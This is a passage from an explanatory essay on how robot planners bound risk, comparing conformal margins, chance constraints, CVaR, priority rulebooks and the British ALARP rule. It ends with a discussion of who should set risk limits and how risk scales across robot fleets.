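For α = 10%, k is 18 and the margin is 51 cm. If the next drive is like the others, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. This argument doesn't depend on a bell curve or a correct standard deviation.

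The margin is also a kind of confidence region, so a planner that keeps it clear of obstacles applies the remedy of Balch and colleagues without assuming Gaussian errors. Noisier drives widen the margin, so dilution can't occur.

The argument requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the rover moves from gravel to sand after the 19th drive, the guarantee no longer applies.

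The 10% is also an average over all drives. If a fifth of them are on sand, the margin could fail on half of those and never on firm ground, and the average would still be 10%. It is also an average over the sets of past drives the designer might have recorded. With only 19 drives on record, there is an 8% chance that they had unusually easy weather or ground and that the margin will fail on more than 20% of future drives.

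Bounding very small risks again requires a lot of data. With 19 drives, the smallest possible α is 5%, and the margin is then the largest deviation, 74 cm. A 1% risk requires at least 99 drives and a one-in-a-million risk at least 999,999, much as the rule of three would suggest.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to robots whose motion model is only approximate. Each past example is a whole planning problem, with its own map, start and goal. The robot follows several plans that solve the problem according to the model, and the score is its largest deviation on any of them. The method then widens every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by the conformal margin. Any ordinary planner can solve the modified problem.

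The simulated tests used 100 problems to set the margin and 100 new ones to check it. One robot was a car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted. The other was a small drone with a learned motion model and random disturbances. When the required chance of success was 90%, all of the drone's plans succeeded, compared with about 55% for a planner that assumed the model was accurate. Fewer problems had a solution under stricter requirements. The tests covered required success rates from 30% to 90%, so they provide little evidence about the 99% or 99.9% that an operator might want.

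Two details weaken the guarantee in practice. The proof uses the largest deviation over every plan that solves a problem, but the experiments used ten plans per problem. The guaranteed probability also covers all problems together, including those for which the planner finds no plan. If it finds plans for only half the problems, a 10% failure rate overall could mean 20% among the plans the robot carries out. The reported success rates were higher than requested, so neither weakness was visible in these tests.

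### Hazards that are not in the model

All these methods widen the margin only around hazards that someone has put in the model. They would not have protected Spirit from the crust that trapped it, or the Waymo cars from the motorway closure they entered.

Such hazards also limit how much a tighter bound can reduce the total risk. Suppose a mission has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing because of a hazard the planner leaves out. Tightening the planner's bound from one in 10,000 to one in a million makes a Gaussian margin 28% wider. It reduces the total risk by only 9%, from 0.11% to just over 0.1%, so the effort would be better spent looking for the missing hazard.

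A mission's risk estimate can include hazards that the planner leaves out. Hejduk and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 pieces of debris at least 1 cm across, of which operators could track about 22,000. Operators can't steer around the rest, but they can add the impact rate from a model of the debris population to the computed risk. For equipment faults, the Autosub team used a fault record and expert estimates. Neither approach would help with a hazard that is absent from the records and that no expert has thought of.

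## Is the probability of failure the right thing to limit?

Suppose two plans for a delivery robot each have a 1% chance of failure. In one, a failure would scrape a wheel, and in the other it would kill a pedestrian. A planner that limits the probability of failure to 1% accepts both and chooses the quicker one.

Some definitions of risk leave out severity. *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2020) defines the risk of a path as the probability that the robot does not finish it, so a crash counts the same as getting stuck. The paper's motivating example is a robot that a response team tried to send through a borehole into Utah's Crandall Canyon mine after the 2007 disaster. All four runs failed. The lowering system broke down on one, debris blocked the hole on another, and a dirty lens ended a third. On the last, the tether tangled and later snapped, and the team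 lost the robot. All four failures count equally under the paper's definition, although only the last was irreversible.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

The usual alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. For a random cost Z and a tail fraction α, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / α }

The minimum occurs at the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most α. The second term adds the excess above that level, so the result is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR equals the expected cost when α is 100% and approaches the worst-case cost as α approaches zero.

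Suppose a scraped wheel costs €500 and the operator values preventing a death at €5 million:

| | Scraped wheel | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost | €5 | €50,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of trips | €100 | €1 million |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | €500 | €5 million |

The expected cost also distinguishes the two plans, but it lets good outcomes offset bad ones, whereas CVaR does not. A certain loss of €50,000 has the same expected cost as the fatal plan, but its CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is €50,000 instead of €5 million. CVaR loses this advantage when the probability of a loss is below α, because it then equals the expected cost divided by α, and limiting one is the same as limiting the other.

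### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should satisfy six axioms. They imagine a certification agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The measure of risk is the size of the deposit:

| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
|---|---|
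| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit |
| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of €100 adds €100 |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the deposits simply add up |
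| Law invariance | Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit |

Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six. A bound on the probability of failure corresponds to a bound on VaR, because VaR is at most zero exactly when the cost exceeds zero with probability at most α. VaR violates only subadditivity.

Suppose two robots each have an independent 0.9% chance of causing a €1 million loss. At the 1% level, each robot's VaR is zero, so neither needs a deposit. Together they have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is €1 million. Under CVaR, the deposit would be €900,000 for each robot alone and about €1,008,000 for the pair, which is less than the €1.8 million sum of the separate deposits.

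Majumdar and Pavone also give an example in which VaR does not reflect a possible catastrophe. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises VaR chooses the second. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

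The example is a weak objection to chance constraints, because an engineer who defined failure as any cost above 3 would find a 20% risk and reject the second controller under any reasonable bound. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but object to them where costs vary. They also doubt that subadditivity applies to low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target, because the robot can't do the two tasks separately.

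### When a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint

A planner can limit CVaR and still bound the probability of failure. Suppose CVaR is applied to the distance by which the rover crosses the cliff edge, which is negative when the rover stays clear. If the chance of crossing were above 1%, every outcome in the worst 1% would be positive, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. Keeping the CVaR at or below zero therefore keeps the chance of crossing at or below 1%.

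The CVaR limit is stricter. With a Gaussian error of 0.5 m standard deviation, it requires a margin of 1.33 m instead of 1.16 m, which lowers the actual risk to about 0.4%. But when planners apply CVaR to distances, the extra margin has little to do with the severity of a failure, since a rover is lost whether it goes 10 cm or a metre over the edge.

In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) prove the same implication for a robot arm that pushes a box into a narrow slot. In simulation, the arm succeeded in 9 of 11 trials when it limited CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, and in 6 of 11 when it used the worst half. The planner estimated CVaR from 16 samples, so its "worst 5%" was a single sample. The researchers acknowledge that the sampled controller does not guarantee the limit that the proof assumes.

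If costs are measured in money, a CVaR limit can bound the probability of each kind of failure according to its cost. For example, if the average cost of the worst 1% of trips may not exceed €100,000, a €500 scrape is acceptable at any probability, but a death valued at €5 million is acceptable only at a probability of up to 0.02%, even if nothing else can go wrong.

### What a plain probability still offers

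Designers can account for severity by setting a separate bound for each kind of failure, as Ono and colleagues did for entering no-fly zones and missing runways. A delivery company might allow a 1% chance of a scrape and a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. The company must draw a line between the two categories, and the planner treats all injuries on the same side of that line alike. But the company does not have to state how much worse an injury is than a scrape, whereas Majumdar and Pavone's axioms start from costs in money.

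A probability is also easier to explain than a CVaR. A resident can understand "at most one trip in a million will seriously injure someone", and an inspector can compare it with the accident record. A CVaR of €400 over the worst 1% of trips could come from a €500 scrape on 0.8% of trips or from a death, valued at €5 million, on one trip in 1.25 million.

Tail averages such as CVaR are hard to estimate from data. Suppose one trip in 10,000 causes a death, valued at €5 million. Deaths then contribute €50,000 to the CVaR over the worst 1% of trips. A test of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of including no deaths, in which case the estimate misses this contribution. If the test includes one death, the estimated contribution is ten times too high. The same shortage of data makes a separate bound on deaths hard to check, but engineers can check a bound on common failures without knowing how bad the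 rarest ones are.

A limit on CVaR can also give inconsistent decisions over time. Suppose a planner accepts a plan only if the average net cost in the worst two-thirds of outcomes is at most zero. The forecast is equally likely to be calm or windy. In calm weather the plan breaks even. In wind it has a one-third chance of losing €12 and a two-thirds chance of gaining €12. The plan is acceptable after either forecast, but before the forecast its CVaR is €3, so the planner rejects it. A limit on the probability of failure can't produce this inconsistency, because the overall probability is the average of the probabilities after each forecast. Majumdar and Pavone recommend calculating CVaR one step at a time, backwards from the end, which removes the inconsistency but produces a number that is harder to interpret.

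The strongest reply in defense of CVaR is that limiting it protects against some of the probability errors described in the previous section. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) explains that CVaR equals the highest expected cost over a set of distributions. When CVaR is computed over the worst 1% of outcomes, this set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the model predicts. A hazard that the model leaves out has zero probability in all of these distributions, so a CVaR limit doesn't protect against it.

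### Underground with STEP

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) uses CVaR to guide robots through unknown terrain. The planner builds a map from laser scans and scores each patch of ground for hazards such as collisions, steps, slopes and slipping. It treats the scores as independent Gaussians and takes their weighted average, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The patch's CVaR is then μ + kσ, where k depends only on the tail fraction.

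Suppose a patch has a mean cost of 0.2, and σ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 as the robot approaches and sees it better:

| Outcomes averaged | CVaR from far away | CVaR close up |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Worst 50% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Worst 10% | 0.55 | 0.29 |

STEP's maps mark anything above 0.5 as risky. If an operator sets the robot to plan for the worst 10% of outcomes, it avoids a poorly seen patch until it has a better view. In 50 simulated maps, cautious settings typically led to long detours, while optimistic settings led to shorter paths.

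Fan and colleagues tested STEP on a wheeled robot in an abandoned subway and a four-legged one in a Californian lava tube. The legged robot explored the whole tube safely, covering 420 m in 24 minutes. The extended version of *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner's use in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for exploring underground sites. When a robot was trapped in ground it rated too dangerous, the planner gradually relaxed the limit until it found a way out. This is a sensible way to avoid freezing, but it means the limit was not a fixed bound on the mission's risk.

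These runs show that a robot can compute CVaR fast enough to use in the field. They don't show that CVaR works better than a chance constraint, because the two are interchangeable when costs are Gaussian. Limiting the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes allows the same patches as limiting the chance of exceeding that same cost to 4%. STEP's costs are also weighted hazard scores, not money, so their CVaR can't be treated as a deposit to cover the damage.

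### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) uses a rulebook that ranks a vehicle's rules by priority instead of putting every harm on one scale. Some rules may be unranked relative to each other. Each rule has its own measure of violation, risk measure and threshold. A plan's score on a rule is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. A better score on a lower-priority rule makes a plan preferable only if the plan scores no worse on the rules above it.

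In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding them ranks above keeping to the lane, which ranks above both keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort. The measure of a collision is the square of the impact speed:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed squared |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 |
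| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – |
| Move over by 1 m | 0 | – |

Slowing gently is more likely to cause a collision because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. With a chance constraint of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, since that breaks no other rule. A tighter bound makes it stop or move over, depending on how far the designer lets it deviate from its lane.

CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing gently, so with a threshold of 200 the rulebook selects slowing gently. This makes a collision ten times as likely in order to reduce the impact speed from 15 to 13.2 m/s, which seems worse for the pedestrians. Over the worst 1%, CVaR is 22.5 for keeping speed and still 175 for slowing, so the order reverses. CVaR over a narrow tail can therefore be almost insensitive to probability, just as a chance constraint ignores severity.

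Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold. But the rulebook makes those choices explicit, so a regulator can see which rule decided the outcome. It also treats all risks below a threshold as equal so that lower-priority rules can affect the choice of manoeuvre.

### A bound becomes an allowance

If an optimiser treats every risk below the limit as equal, it can choose a plan right at the limit. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the planner may then miss a much safer plan that is almost as good by its other objectives, like the design in Bordley and Pollock's example that costs a penny more.

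Their controller reverses the priorities by first finding, at each step, the control inputs least likely to violate the safety constraint in the next step, then choosing among them for speed or energy use. It can still choose an input when none is completely safe, whereas an ordinary chance-constrained planner may find no solution.

Taken literally, this rule means that any reduction in risk would justify any delay, and a car that minimised its risk over a whole journey would stay parked. Brüdigam and colleagues avoid this mainly by minimising risk only one step ahead, because doing so over many steps makes the controller nearly as cautious as a worst-case planner. But a controller that does not account for risk beyond the next step may steer the car into a situation with no safe way out.

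### As low as reasonably practicable

The British legal rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) lies between using the whole risk allowance and minimising risk whatever the sacrifice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, follows a test from the courts under which an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

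This directly contradicts a planner that picks the cheapest plan within its bound. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the test into a formula, under which a measure is not worth taking if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is above 1 and depends on the circumstances. A planner can follow the same rule under a ceiling Δ by minimising

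C + D × V × r, subject to r ≤ Δ

where C is the plan's cost, r its risk, V the value of preventing the failure and D the disproportion factor. It is the combined bound and penalty from earlier, with the penalty deliberately set above the value of the harm.

Suppose a delivery robot may carry at most a 10-in-a-million risk of seriously injuring someone on each trip, and the operator values preventing such an injury at €1 million:

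| Route | Cost | Injuries per million trips | Extra cost ÷ extra benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | €3 | 9 | – |
| Side streets | €6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Cycle path | €15 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Long detour | €42 | 0.5 | 54 |

The last column compares each route with the one above it. For example, moving from the main road to the side streets costs €3 and prevents four injuries per million trips, worth €4 a trip. A planner with only the ceiling takes the main road. A planner using ordinary cost–benefit analysis (D = 1) takes the side streets. With D = 3, it takes the cycle path but still rejects the detour.

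The ceiling matters when safety is very expensive. If the only choices were a €2 route with 20 injuries per million trips and an €80 route with nine, even D = 3 would favour the cheaper route. The ceiling rules it out, so the operator must pay €80 or cancel the trip.

V can be based on evidence, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values for preventing deaths and other harms. Errors in r still affect the calculation. If the real risk is ten times the computed one, the planner gives safety a tenth of the weight it should. The planner also compares only the plans it has, so it can't suggest design changes such as softer bumpers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that most cases can be decided by established good practice, without such a calculation. For a delivery robot, that might mean a walking-pace speed limit near pedestrians,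 whatever the planner computes.

### Who may set the bound?

The owner of an underwater vehicle can reasonably choose how much risk of losing it to accept, because the owner bears the loss. A passenger in a self-flying aircraft can also accept a risk to their own life, but their acceptance does not determine how much risk the flight may impose on people below.

One ethical view is that we should add up everyone's gains and losses. This can justify sending every delivery past the same house if it saves enough customers enough time, even though one family then bears most of the danger. The opposite view is that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk without consent. Applied strictly, this would forbid nearly all driving, because no driver can get consent from every pedestrian.

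In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly fits this criterion, because most people who face danger from cars also benefit from them. A robot fleet fits less well if its customers live in one district and its robots drive through another.

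If a planner prices injuries at the compensation a court would award, and awards depend on lost earnings, it will tend to choose routes through poorer neighbourhoods. Assigning the same value to every person's safety avoids this.

British practice also protects people who did not choose the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major industrial hazards, says the legal duty covers employees "and others". HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* suggests a maximum annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regards an annual risk of about one in a million as broadly acceptable.

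These limits apply to one person's risk over a year, so a bound on each trip can't enforce them. Suppose 50 robots pass a house every day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the resident. The resident's yearly risk is about one in 55,000, which is below the ceiling but 18 times the broadly acceptable level. Varying the routes would reduce the resident's risk without changing the total risk, but a planner can account for this benefit only if it tracks each person's risk.

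An operator should not set the bound alone, because it gains from each extra trip while others bear part of the risk. Abrahamsen and Aven argue that authorities should define such criteria, because companies' interests can differ from society's. An authority can also hear from residents before it decides, which is probably the closest that people on a public street can come to consenting to the risk.

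### From one robot to a fleet

A risk that is negligible for one robot can injure someone every week in a large fleet. Suppose each trip has a one-in-a-million risk of a serious injury, and each robot makes 20 trips a day:

| Robots | Expected serious injuries a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0073 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 73 | almost 100% |

The fleet of 10,000 would need a bound of one in 73 million per trip to average one injury a year. Whether the bound should be that strict depends partly on what the fleet replaces. If vans making the same deliveries would injure 150 people a year, a fleet that injures 73 is an improvement.

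Fleet size does change what is reasonably practicable. Suppose a €10 million redesign of the robot's sensors would halve the risk. It would prevent injuries valued at about €3,650 a year for a single robot, but €36.5 million a year for 10,000 robots, so the operator of the larger fleet could not call the cost disproportionate. The cost of a longer route, however, grows with the number of trips, as its benefit does. As a fleet expands, its operator should therefore spend more on improvements that every robot can share.

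Robots can share faults too. Imagine two fleets that each average one serious injury a year. In one, the injuries are independent. In the other, the only danger is a software fault that has a 0.1% chance of appearing each year and would injure 1,000 people:

| Fleet | Chance of any injury in a year | Average injuries in the worst 0.1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 63% | about 6 |
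| Shared software fault | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A bound on the probability of any injury in a year strongly favours the fleet with the shared fault. The two fleets have the same expected number of injuries but differ in CVaR. HSE (2025) similarly distinguishes the risk to the most exposed individuals from the risk to society as a whole, and weighs both.

No operator will have enough data to estimate the probability of a software fault that occurs once in 1,000 years. But an operator with 10,000 robots can limit the severity of such a fault by installing each update on 100 of them first. If a fault that would injure 1,000 people across the whole fleet appears at this stage, it will injure about ten.
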